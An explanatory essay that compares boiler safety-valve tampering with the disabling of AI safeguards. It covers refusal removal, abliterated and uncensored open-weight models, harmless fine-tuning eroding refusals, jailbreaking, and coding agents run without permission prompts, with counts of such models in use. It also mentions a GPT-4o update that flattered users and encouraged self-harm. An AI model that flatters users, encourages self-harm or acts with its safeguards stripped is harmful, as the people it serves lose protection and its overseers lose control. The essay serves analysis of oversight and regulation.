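# Why deployers disable AI safeguards, and what boiler safety regulation learned about tampering

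## What boiler safety valves and AI safeguards do, and what counts as disabling them

A safeguard is a device, setting or trained behaviour meant to stop a machine or an AI model from doing harm. Operators sometimes disable them. Nineteenth-century boiler attendants hung extra weights on safety valves, wedged them or tied them down, so the boiler ran at a higher pressure than its makers or inspectors had allowed. Companies and individuals who run AI models now remove a model's trained refusals or switch off the software that screens its answers.

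The record on boilers is much longer than the record on AI. Engineers, insurers and legislators spent decades trying to stop people from tampering with safety valves, and they recorded much of what happened. How far that experience applies to AI depends on how the two kinds of safeguard work and on who can interfere with them.

### How a boiler stores energy

Water boils at 212 °F (100 °C) at ordinary air pressure. In a closed boiler, the steam presses on the water and raises its boiling point, so the water can stay liquid at well over 300 °F. The steam drives the engine, but most of the stored energy is in the hot water.

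The boiler releases that energy when its shell tears. Marten, chief engineer to a company in the English Midlands that inspected and insured boilers, described the sequence in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872). As soon as the first tear opens, the pressure on the water drops. The water is much too hot to stay liquid at the lower pressure, so steam forms throughout it and continues the destruction.

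An accident at a St Louis box factory in April 2017 gives an idea of the scale. The bottom of a steel tank gave way. The tank stored hot water and was attached to two steam generators. It was not a boiler, but the physics is the same. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Factual Investigative Update* describes about 510 gallons of water at 330 °F and 100 pounds per square inch (psi). Part of the water flashed into steam and expanded to about 75 times the volume of the tank. The 1,952 lb tank went through the roof, was still moving at about 120 mph when it cleared the building, and came down some 520 feet away. One worker died at the factory, and three people died in the building where the tank landed.

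The CSB estimated the energy as equal to about 350 lb of TNT. That figure counts all the heat in the water above the temperature of its surroundings, but only part of that heat can throw a tank into the air. Babcock & Wilcox's *Steam* (1889) quotes the American engineer Robert Thurston, who estimated that a cubic foot of heated water at 60 to 70 psi has about the energy of one pound of gunpowder. By that estimate, the St Louis tank held the energy of about 70 lb of gunpowder, or rather more, given its higher pressure. Babcock & Wilcox made a rival type of boiler and had a commercial reason to stress the danger of ordinary boilers, but even the lower figure is enough to wreck a building.

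### How a weighted-lever valve limits the pressure

A safety valve lets steam out of a boiler before the pressure becomes dangerous. The simplest kind is a metal plug held down in a hole in the boiler by a weight. When the steam pushes up harder than the weight pushes down, the plug lifts, steam escapes and the pressure stops rising. The hole must be large enough to release steam as fast as the fire makes it, or the pressure will keep rising even with the valve open.

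A high-pressure boiler would need an awkwardly heavy weight, so makers put a lever across the valve. The lever pivots at one end, bears down on the valve a short way along, and carries the weight near its far end. If the weight hangs ten times as far from the pivot as the valve does, each pound of iron presses on the valve with ten pounds of force. The opening pressure is then:

opening pressure = (weight × lever ratio) ÷ area of the valve

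A 100 lb weight on a 10-to-1 lever puts a load of 100 × 10 = 1,000 lb on a safety valve. If the valve has an area of 10 square inches, it opens at 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 psi. Hanging another 50 lb at the same point raises the load to 1,500 lb, and the valve then stays shut until the boiler reaches 150 psi. Cressy (1918), in *All About Engines*, started from the opening pressure and calculated that a valve of 4 square inches needs a load of 240 lb to open at 60 psi, and so a 24 lb weight on a 10-to-1 lever.

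The calculation leaves out the weight of the lever and the valve. The size of the error depends on the design. *Lever Safety Valve*, a University of South Florida page, reproduces an 1891 exercise that includes both weights. The valve weighs 4 lb, has an area of 4 square inches and sits three inches from the pivot. The lever weighs 6 lb, and its centre of gravity is seven inches from the pivot. Together they add 18 lb to the load, or 4.5 psi, on a valve meant to open at 120 psi.

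In the worked example, adding fifty pounds of iron, which one man can lift, raised the limit by half. Often he did not need the iron, because on valves where the weight slides along the lever, moving it from 30 inches out to 45 has the same effect. Either way, the valve still looks and behaves like a valve, but it opens at a higher pressure.

A boiler's working pressure is the highest steam pressure at which it may run. An overloaded valve is one that somebody has weighted or screwed down so that it opens only above that pressure. A sound boiler has strength in reserve, so overloading the valve does not by itself burst the boiler, but it uses up that reserve. A valve in perfect order cannot save a boiler that has lost its strength, and Marten thought it "far more often the case" that wear or corrosion had weakened a boiler until it gave way at its ordinary pressure. A drop in accidents is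 therefore poor evidence of a drop in tampering, and vice versa.

### The layers of protection around an AI model

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer (the organisation that trains it) sets during training. No single part of the system corresponds to a safety valve, so developers surround the model with several imperfect protections, hoping that one will catch what another lets through. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a government-commissioned review of research, calls this by its usual name, defence in depth.

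Refusal training is the innermost layer. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on human ratings of its answers, so that it tends to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. The resulting tendency is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, and it has exceptions. Nobody can calculate when a model will refuse in the way that anyone can calculate the pressure at which a valve opens.

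Filters are programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Because a filter is separate from the model, a person can remove it without changing the model's weights.

A model often reaches the public through a third party called a deployer, a person or organisation that runs the model or builds a product on it, such as a bank with a chatbot for its customers. Deployers choose the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, the tools it may use, and sometimes how strict a filter is. They can also confine the model to a closed environment, or "sandbox", where its mistakes do limited damage.

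Those settings matter most for agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf by sending emails, buying things or running code. Many agents stop and ask for permission before a risky step. Bengio and colleagues describe controls that require the user to explicitly confirm an agent's plan before it goes ahead. How well such a prompt works depends on the person reading it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system more than it deserves.

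Terms of use, the outermost layer, are contract rules that don't physically prevent anything. They have force because the developer can watch how customers use the model, check who they are and close their accounts.

Who controls each of these layers depends mainly on where the model runs. The developer can run it on its own servers, where users send requests and receive answers without having the weights. It can also publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

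| Layer | Model reached through the developer's servers | Model whose weights the deployer has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer, though some developers let customers train an adapted version | The deployer |
| Filters | The developer; the deployer can add more | The deployer, who can leave them out |
| Deployer's settings | The deployer, within limits that the developer sets | The deployer, with no technical limit |
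| Permission prompts | Whoever supplies the agent software, and the user as far as that software allows | The deployer, who can choose or rewrite the software |
| Terms of use | The developer, who can monitor use and cut off access | The developer can attach a licence but has no general view of how people use the model |

Downloading a model gives the deployer control of almost everything in the table. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. People can also remove trained refusals from downloaded weights, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) collected 8,608 repositories of models whose labels suggested such changes. The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025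 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because copies were already on other people's machines.

Some arrangements fall between the two columns. For example, a hosting company can download an open-weight model and offer it to the public over the internet. Its customers see an ordinary online service with filters they cannot access, but the company has all the freedom described in the right-hand column.

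### Makers, owners and enginemen

The maker of a nineteenth-century boiler designed it and fitted the safety valve, the owner bought it and decided how hard it should work, and the engineman fired it, watched the gauge and had the valve within reach all day. The maker corresponds fairly well to an AI developer, the owner to a deployer, and the engineman to an end user (the person who types the request or sets the agent its task). One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model on a laptop is both deployer and end user.

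The parallel is looser between the engineman and the end user of an AI product. The engineman was the owner's employee and was supposed to follow orders, while the end user is more often a customer whom the deployer has never met and cannot instruct. When a boiler's valve was found overloaded, the suspects were a handful of people on one site, whereas a hosted model may have millions of users.

Someone outside the three could also set the limit. Minnesota Statutes (2009), under the heading *Penalty for Unlawful Operation*, forbid anyone to apply a higher pressure than the law or "the inspector, officer, or person authorized to limit the same" allows. An owner who overloads the valve on his own boiler is therefore tampering, because he has no authority to change the limit.

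### What counts as disabling

Disabling or tampering with a safeguard means deliberately making it ineffective without permission from whoever is responsible for it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), an international standard for the interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens its guard, calls this "defeat" and advises designers on minimising it where they could reasonably foresee it.

Each part of the definition excludes something. A safeguard that breaks by accident has failed. If someone had a duty to maintain it and did not, that is neglect. An owner who resets a valve to match a higher working pressure, which an inspector approved after testing the boiler, has made an authorised adjustment. Someone who picks a product that never had the safeguard, such as a model released without refusal training, has not disabled anything, though the choice may be unwise.

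The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Locking a valve stops people from adding weight to it, but doesn't prevent rust and may even hide it. The historical sources often group the categories together. Marten's list of causes has one heading for excess pressure, which covers valves that were wedged or overweighted, "in some cases intentionally", along with "other acts of carelessness". The Minnesota law covers wilful acts, ignorance and gross neglect by an engineer in a single clause. A legislature may have good reason to punish all three, but anyone counting how often people tampered has to separate them.

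Legal definitions of tampering can also be narrower. The Montana Code Annotated (2023) has a section, dating from 1895, headed *Tampering with safety valve a misdemeanor*. It covers tampering that lets a boiler carry more pressure than its inspection certificate allows. A court can compare the pressure the valve allows with the limit on the certificate. AI refusals have no such numerical limit, so whether a change to them counts as disabling has to depend more on whether it was permitted.

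For downloaded models, it can be hard to tell whether a deployer had permission to remove a safeguard, because open-weight licences vary. Some restrict what people may do with the model, and others allow almost any change. Where a licence forbids harmful uses, a deployer who removes the model's refusals to serve those uses clearly acts without permission. Even under the most permissive licences, removing the refusals is better classed as disabling unless the developer has approved that particular change, although it may break no contract. A deployer can argue, with some force, that the right to alter the weights includes the right to remove the refusals. But the developer may have granted that right so that people could adapt the model to new languages or to medical notes, so it is weak evidence that the developer agreed to the loss of a protection it had taken trouble to build.

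### Hard cases

A valve that has rusted shut is as useless as one that somebody has wedged shut, but nobody disabled it on purpose. This is failure, or neglect if the engineman ought to have tested the valve. Engineers knew that valves stuck in their seats, and they recommended a handle so that the attendant could lift the valve and check it. A harder case is an owner who learns that the valve has stuck and keeps the fire going because the extra pressure is convenient. This is gross neglect, and morally it may be as bad as wedging the valve, but a lock or a stronger valve housing would not have stopped him because he did nothing to the valve.

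The St Louis tank is a similar case. Corrosion had thinned a ring of old metal that a repair in 2012 had left in place. Weeks after that repair, the contractor proposed replacing the whole bottom section, but this was never done. On the Friday before the accident, the factory's engineers saw the tank leaking and shut the system down. The factory restarted it on Monday morning, with a repair technician due that afternoon. Much of this can be criticised, but nothing in the CSB's account suggests that anyone had overridden a safety device.

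A deployer who switches off a filter through an official setting is making an authorised adjustment, provided the developer offers that setting to that customer for that purpose. For example, a hospital may need to discuss drug overdoses, which a general-purpose filter would block. If the developer reserves the setting for approved customers and the deployer lies to obtain it, switching off the filter counts as disabling it. Suppose instead that an agent's maker provides a button that stops the permission prompts, but an employer has told its staff not to use it. An employee who presses the button is disabling a safeguard, even with the maker's permission, because the employer is responsible for the safeguard in that workplace.

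Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples to suit it to a particular job, and it can weaken refusals unintentionally. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines this effect using training data that contain nothing harmful and no examples of refusing. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer, as judged by another AI model. A model fresh from safety training scores close to zero, but harmless fine-tuning can undo that. According to the paper, this happens because the new training disturbs the mechanism that steers a harmful request towards a refusal.

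Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, became substantially less safe after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. The decline was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful material. Deployers can't prevent this simply by screening the data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that software that detects toxic text can catch openly harmful examples, but not the harmless ones that weaken safety training, because they contain no toxic text.

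If fine-tuning a model to mark arithmetic homework removes some of its refusals, the deployer has not disabled anything, because the loss was not deliberate. Whether it was neglect depends on what the deployer could have known and done. Researchers have documented this effect since at least 2023, and testing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning would reveal it. Deployers can also use other fine-tuning methods, such as the one *RefusalGuard* proposes, which kept much more of the safety training intact but may reduce performance. In a separate trial, with harmful training data and a different model, its accuracy on the same kind of maths problem was 63.5%, against 72.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. A deployer who tests, finds the refusals gone and releases the model anyway is like the owner with the stuck valve. The weights alone may not reveal which of these happened, so evidence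 of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a model name or description that advertises the missing refusals.

The last case is jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of a refusal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rewording a request is sometimes enough. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* distinguishes jailbreaking from permanent changes to the weights. Jailbreaking still meets the definition of disabling, because the user deliberately makes the safeguard ineffective without permission for the length of the conversation, though one can argue that the user has altered nothing and has only found an existing gap. The closest boiler equivalent is an engineman who leans on the safety valve's lever for a few minutes. The valve works again when he lets go, and no other boiler is affected, whereas an altered copy of a model stays altered and can be passed on to others.

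Deception makes the difference here. If a nurse meets a refusal, truthfully explains that she needs to know a drug's lethal dose to treat a patient, and then gets an answer, she has disabled nothing, because she only supplied information the model lacked. Someone who invents the same story has jailbroken the model, even if the words are identical, and the model and the developer's records may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

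## How common disabling is and how it can be measured

Most people who disable a safeguard don't report it, so estimates of how common disabling is have to rely on one of three counts. Inspectors can count the disabled safeguards they find on working boilers. Investigators can count the accidents they attribute to disabling. They can also count all accidents, which is easiest because a boiler explosion is hard to hide.

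The inspection count comes closest to measuring how common disabling is, since it includes boilers that ran for years with an overloaded valve and never burst. The Hartford company, an American boiler insurer, kept such counts. But inspectors see only the boilers whose owners let them in, and an owner who knows the date of the visit can take the extra weight off beforehand.

The number of accidents blamed on tampering depends on how many people tamper, how often tampering leads to an accident, and whether the investigator notices it and thinks it was the cause. The total number of accidents also depends on everything else that can go wrong with a boiler.

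### Why explosions can fall while tampering continues

Suppose a district has 10,000 boilers, and 1,000 of them have overloaded valves. In a typical year, one in 1,000 of the ordinary boilers explodes, and three in 1,000 of the overloaded ones do. The district can expect twelve explosions a year, nine among the ordinary boilers and three among the overloaded ones.

Owners then replace their corroded plates and buy stronger boilers, and both risks fall by two-thirds. The district now expects three explosions among the ordinary boilers and one among the overloaded ones. The total has fallen from twelve to four, although 1,000 valves are still overloaded. Counting only the accidents blamed on tampering would probably mislead as well, because explosions of overloaded boilers have fallen from three to one. Even if the number of overloaded valves had doubled to 2,000, the district would expect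 fewer than five explosions.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real explosions had a similar mix of causes. Marten recorded 219 British explosions in the four years to June 1870, and attributed 89 to worn-out, corroded or burnt plates and 25 to undue pressure. Preventing all 89 would have cut the total by 41%, even if people had continued to overload safety valves just as often.

### Marten's table of causes

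Marten collected every explosion he could find since the start of the century and presented the list to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in 1866. It had 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He reprinted the paper in 1872 with later figures and a breakdown by country. About a third of the 1,046 turn out to have happened abroad. (His tables call the rest "English", but he uses the same word for the whole United Kingdom.)

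| Cause | All countries, to June 1866 | British only, to June 1866 | British only, June 1866 to June 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn-out, corroded or burnt plates | 145 | 92 | 89 |
| Over-pressure | 137 | 132 | 25 |
| Bad construction, weak tubes or lack of repair | 244 | 136 | 69 |
| Shortness of water, deposits or badly placed flues | 114 | 106 | 28 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 | 6 | 2 |
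| Uncertain | 397 | 247 | 6 |
| Total | 1,046 | 719 | 219 |

Over-pressure accounts for 13% of the 1,046 explosions, or 21% of the 649 with a stated cause. Among explosions with a stated cause, the share is 28% for British ones and only 3% for foreign ones. The share probably depends as much on Marten's sources as on the boilers, because most of the foreign explosions were on ships and he relied on whatever reports reached him. He warned that the causes were "no doubt incorrect in many cases".

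The British columns also seem to show opposite trends in over-pressure. Its share of explosions with a stated cause fell from 28% to 12%, but the number of over-pressure explosions rose from about two a year in the earlier column, which covers about 66 years, to about six a year in the later one, which covers only four. Better records could explain much of both changes, because the share of British explosions with an uncertain cause fell from a third to 3%, and Marten had far more reports to work from. Without the number of boilers at work in each period, nobody can turn either figure into a rate per boiler.

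### What the over-pressure heading includes and misses

Marten's heading covers carelessness as well as tampering, so not all 137 cases were deliberate tampering. In one clear case of tampering, somebody fastened three bricks to the valve lever and lit the fires earlier than usual, hoping to build up steam overnight for the morning. In other cases nobody had touched the valve. At Bilston in May 1866, for example, a boiler burst because its safety valve had stuck from never being used. In the later period, nine of the 25 over-pressure explosions were household boilers whose pipes had frozen, so at most 16 could have involved tampering.

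The heading also misses some tampering. At Walsall in January 1866, someone had carefully stuffed a boiler's whistle, presumably its alarm, with hemp. Marten suspected "intentional unfair usage", but a recording gauge showed the pressure had been only slightly above normal, and he blamed the boiler's weak shape and frequent repairs. Later that month, a farm boiler exploded at York with its only safety valve screwed down tight and no pressure gauge. Marten blamed dirt, which had let the plates overheat, and a design that made cleaning impossible. An inspection the day before would have found a disabled safeguard on either boiler, but neither explosion is counted among those blamed on disabling.

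Inquests were another source of error. Much of what Marten knew about early explosions came from them, and coroners held them only when somebody had died. An inquest could end in a verdict of manslaughter, and Marten thought witnesses held back for fear of incriminating someone. An engineman who had seen a colleague hang a weight on the lever therefore had good reason not to mention it.

Juries could also be too quick to blame boiler attendants. Many people believed that boilers exploded only when the attendant let the water run low, and Marten complained that attendants were "often condemned almost unheard". A jury that already suspected the attendant might blame carelessness when the real fault was a weak tube. Frightened witnesses would have the opposite effect, making tampering look rarer than it was. The table doesn't show which error was larger.

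### A removed relief valve in Hong Kong

Modern investigators can examine the wreckage more thoroughly, and sometimes it leaves little doubt about tampering. The Hong Kong Labour Department's *Brief Accident Cases of Boilers and Pressure Vessels in Hong Kong* (2008) describes a 1997 explosion at a herbal tea shop. The owner brewed tea in a large pressure cooker, which the law treated as a boiler. Somebody had replaced its safety valve with an ordinary stop valve, which opens only by hand. Somebody had also removed the relief valve, a second protection, and plugged the hole with a nut and bolt. The owner shut the stop valve and left the cooker on the stove. It burst at an estimated pressure of more than 450 kilopascals (about 65 psi), and falling glass slightly injured a baby in the waiting area. The department concluded that the original fittings could have prevented the explosion.

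Even here, the evidence of intent is incomplete. The department does not say who changed the valves. The operating instructions were in English, which the owner could not read, and he relied on what the salesman had told him. The alterations were deliberate, but whoever made them may not have understood what the valves were for.

Other cases in the same booklet show how an inspector who relies on seals can be misled. Inspectors seal a safety valve after setting it, so a missing seal suggests interference. The seals were missing in two fatal accidents with kiers, the pressurised vats in which textile factories bleach cloth, but the immediate cause of both was that workers had opened the lid while hot liquid or steam was still inside. In a third accident, a steam pipe failed and scalded a worker. The boiler's safety valves had intact seals but opened at 30% above the permitted pressure. A count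 of missing or broken seals would have included the two kiers but not the boiler, whose valves were set too high.

### Counts of uncensored AI models

Most evidence of accidents caused by disabled AI safeguards is anecdotal. A victim of fraud sees only the email and may never learn whether the sender used an uncensored model, a jailbreak or no AI at all. Researchers have instead counted the altered models that people offer for download. They have mainly looked on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish each model in its own online folder, or repository.

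The simplest method is to search for labels. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found its 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". The search terms also included "roleplay", which can bring in fiction-writing models that still refuse dangerous requests. The search misses altered models with uninformative labels.

The study then tested whether the labels were accurate. It gave 20 modified models and five unmodified ones 50 prompts, most of them plain requests for something harmful. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. These were two separate groups, not the same models before and after modification. One unmodified model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 39%, while the other four complied with 18% or less. The study chose the 20 modified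 models to cover the main model families, preferring larger and newer models that appeared to be modified. The test is good evidence that models labeled as modified usually do refuse less, but it can't show how many of the other repositories hold models that have stopped refusing.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find uncensored models that aren't labelled as such. They collected 17,104 models and recorded which other models each one came from and what data its makers had trained it on. They trained a program on known examples to classify the rest. For instance, a model is probably uncensored if it descends from an uncensored model and its maker fine-tuned it on toxic text. The program classed 11,598 models as uncensored. They tested a sample of 84 of these, which answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models classed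 as censored.

The count is high partly because it includes any model without proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had them. The most downloaded model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, was originally released without such safeguards, so there were none to disable.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original models from copies. Its search used 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and covered everything published by 15 prolific accounts. Of the 17,727 candidates it found, OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30% and classed 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies, which are easier to run on a home computer. Most of the rest were blends of several models. Nobody checked these classifications against human judgement, so their error rate is unknown.

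The last figure covers only "abliterated" models, whose makers edit the weights directly to suppress refusals. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Michigan Public).

| Source | Date of data | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models that appear to lack safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
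| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories with labels that suggest altered safeguards, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the sources count copies. If one person removes a model's refusals and four others repackage the result, 10a Labs counts one original and four copies, while a keyword search may count five repositories. Adding 10a Labs' originals and copies gives 11,635, almost the same as Lin and colleagues' total. The match is largely a coincidence, because the two studies used different definitions and collected their data eight months apart.

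The growth in supply does look real. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models per month before November 2025, when a free tool that automates the work came into use, and about 338 per month afterwards.

### From published models to models in use

The fact that somebody published a model in a repository doesn't show that anybody runs it. Download figures are only slightly better evidence of use, because someone who rents a fresh cloud computer for each session may download the same model dozens of times, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face gave no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The others had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

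Counting applications comes a step closer to measuring use. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous. The most common type was a general-purpose chatbot.

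New applications began to increase faster in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models, so they did not simply follow the supply of models. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download a model and run it on one's own computer. However, an application on GitHub is published code and may have no users.

Some Ollama users leave their servers open to the internet, so researchers can find and count them. This is the closest AI equivalent to inspecting boilers on site. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 such servers over 293 days. According to The Hacker News (2026), 201 of them, or about one in 870, used prompt templates (standing instructions for the model) that removed the model's safety guardrails.

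The true share could be a good deal higher. An uncensored model doesn't need a special template to stop it refusing. The scan also covered only servers their owners had exposed, perhaps often by mistake, and people with something to hide may be more careful. Intent is uncertain here too. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) explains that anyone who reaches an exposed server can add, copy or delete its models, so a stranger may have changed what the scan found.

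### Filters in hosted services

There is little evidence on how often companies switch off the filters in hosted services, but that doesn't mean it is rare. A developer that runs a filter on its own servers can see which customers have changed the settings, but outsiders usually can't.

Some companies openly sell access to models without the usual refusals. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French company Mistral and offers it to paying customers. Lin and colleagues examined web applications listed in directories of AI tools and found 52 that ran on uncensored models. At least a quarter of the open-weight models behind these applications were used in breach of their licences. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, in October 2025. These findings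 don't show how many ordinary businesses have turned a filter off.

The closest available figures concern permission prompts. The security company UpGuard (2026) reported that one in five developers had let AI coding agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. UpGuard based this on 18,470 settings files from public GitHub repositories for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each file lists what the agent may do in one project without asking, such as deleting files or downloading from the web.

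People who publish their settings may be less careful than those who don't, and UpGuard sells protection against this kind of risk. More importantly, Claude Code lets its users grant these permissions, and a settings file doesn't show whether an employer had forbidden them.

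## What the person who disables a safeguard gains, and who bears the risk

A programmer who turns off a coding agent's permission prompts saves a little time on every task. If the agent later deletes a customer's records, the customer may lose far more than the programmer gained. An engineman who hung extra weight on a safety valve made a similar trade, but he was also at risk himself because he usually stood next to the boiler.

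### The choice as an inequality

For the person deciding, disabling a safeguard pays when:

B > p·s·L + q·F

B is the gain, p·s·L is the accident loss the decider can expect to bear, and q·F is the penalty they can expect. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | What the decider gains by disabling the safeguard | $2,000 |
| p | The added chance of an accident | 0.1% |
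| L | The total loss from an accident, whoever suffers it | $10 million |
| s | The share of that loss that falls on the decider | 5% |
| q | The chance that somebody catches the decider | 1% or 50% |
| F | The penalty for being caught | See below |

The decider's expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × $10 million = $500, so without a penalty they come out $1,500 ahead. The total expected loss for everyone is 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000, five times the decider's $2,000 gain.

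A penalty deters this person only if q·F is more than $1,500. If inspectors catch one offender in a hundred, the penalty has to be above $150,000. If they catch half, anything above $3,000 is enough. Many people could not pay $150,000, and raising a fine beyond what someone can pay does not deter them any further, so better detection may be the only practical way to make fines work.

Raising s would also help, because a decider who had to bear more than 20% of the loss would leave the safeguard alone even with no penalty. But 20% of $10 million is $2 million, which most people don't have either. Insurance can lower s further by paying the decider's share, a problem known as moral hazard.

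The inequality leaves out conscience, which would stop many people from tampering with a safety valve even if they could profit. It also assumes that a single person makes the decision and estimates p and q correctly.

### Whether people know the risk

Owners cannot judge a small risk well from their own experience. If overloading a valve adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an explosion each year, an owner who does it for ten years has a 99% chance of seeing no explosion as a result. If it adds 1 percentage point, he still has a 90% chance. Ten years without an explosion are therefore almost no evidence of which risk he is running, though he may well feel vindicated.

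Steamboat passengers sometimes took a safe arrival as evidence of the captain's skill, even when he had taken risks. Kuenker (2016), in *In the Unlikely Event*, a history of steam transport disasters in America, describes the *Moselle*, a new boat that made several record trips in 1838. After a fast run to Cincinnati, the passengers gave the captain a card praising his "skill and prudence". According to one passenger on that run, the captain had held in steam at stops and thrown rosin on the fires to make them burn hotter. The boat blew up outside Cincinnati soon afterwards. In 1875 a *Harper's* editorial complained that when ships ran through fog at full speed and arrived safely, passengers credited the captain's skill.

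These were passengers, who knew little about boilers. The people who handled the valves may have judged the danger better. At least one steamboat mechanic, whose account appears below, knew that what he was doing was dangerous.

How much a mistaken estimate of p matters depends on s. In the example, p would have to be four times higher before the decider's own expected loss matched the $2,000 gain, so teaching this person the true risk would not change the decision. Someone who bears the whole loss and knows the correct p expects to lose $10,000 and leaves the safeguard alone. If they think the risk is a tenth of what it is, they expect to lose only $1,000 and disable it. Safety education is therefore more likely to work on an engineman, who may die in the explosion, than on an owner who lives across town.

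AI deployers get even less feedback than boiler owners, who almost certainly knew when their boilers had exploded. If a stranger uses a company's unfiltered chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the company may never find out, and its estimate of p may stay close to zero no matter how many people lose money.

### Speed and output

More steam made American steamboats faster, and faster boats earned more money. They could make more trips in a year and reach a port before their rivals to collect the waiting passengers and freight. Kuenker describes a mail line between Louisville and Cincinnati that rescheduled its boats to run directly against new competitors, and the stronger boats usually won the informal races that followed.

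Crews had their own reasons to disable safeguards. Wilson Daniels, a former captain, recalled that a man's pride and popularity depended on being "known as a hot and fast engineer". Followers reportedly bet up to $40,000 on an 1853 race between the *Eclipse* and the *A. L. Shotwell*. An 1856 song, "Mississippi Boat Race", joked that the telegraph was too slow "when safety valves are tied below". The writer evidently expected the audience to understand the joke, though the song isn't evidence of how often crews tied valves down.

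Passengers encouraged steamboats to run fast, although they bore much of the risk. In 1852 a New York judge, Samuel Betts, told a grand jury that the public itself pushed steamboats to go faster. The *Cincinnati Daily Gazette* admitted after the *Moselle* disaster that its praise of the boat's speed had probably fed the captain's ambition. The people harmed when a safeguard is removed would not always have objected to its removal, though few passengers can have known what the engineer was doing to the valve.

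The *Moselle* explosion is weaker evidence of tampering than it first appears. About 150 of the boat's 260 to 280 passengers were dead or missing afterward, and newspapers blamed the captain for showing off as he left port. A citizens' committee led by John Locke concluded that the most direct cause was more steam than the boilers could stand, which would have built up because steam wasn't released during the stop. Locke also ranked badly built machinery and poorly trained engineers high among the causes of such explosions. A crew can build up too much pressure without tampering with a valve, and Kuenker's account of the report doesn't mention a tied or weighted one.

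Racing was dangerous in other ways too. The *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson in July 1852 while racing another steamboat for business, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new steamboat law 33 days later. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, the law forbade captains and engineers to load or obstruct a safety valve but did not forbid racing. The law therefore added a penalty for tampering to the inequality but left most of the gain from tampering.

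On land, the gain from extra steam rose and fell with demand for the factory's goods. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the historian Fressoz reports that boiler explosions followed the economic cycle. When orders were plentiful, owners pushed their boilers to the limit and put off maintenance. This fits the idea that people take more risks when B is larger, but it isn't direct evidence of tampering. Postponed repairs and longer running hours could also have caused more explosions, even if nobody touched the valve. Fressoz gives no figures that separate these effects.

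With AI, the comparable gain is the time people save by not waiting for approvals. The programmers in UpGuard's data who let coding agents act without asking presumably did so to get more work done. The gain, B, can also include relief from false alarms and needless refusals.

### Customers who pay for fewer limits

A company can also make money by selling access to models without safeguards. Venice.ai, which commissioned the version of a Mistral model discussed earlier, is the clearest commercial example. 10a Labs describes Venice as a marketplace with 144 models for text, images, video and audio. Venice offers mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside others that it advertises as uncensored.

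Venice Uncensored 1.1 costs only $0.20 per million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, so a customer can have it read the equivalent of several novels for 20 cents. A version for role play costs $0.50. These prices suggest that enough customers want models with fewer limits to make them worth selling, even alongside well-known alternatives. They don't show how much extra people will pay for fewer limits, because 10a Labs doesn't compare them with the prices of the same models with their refusals intact. Venice.ai reports that the model it commissioned refuses only 2.2% of requests.

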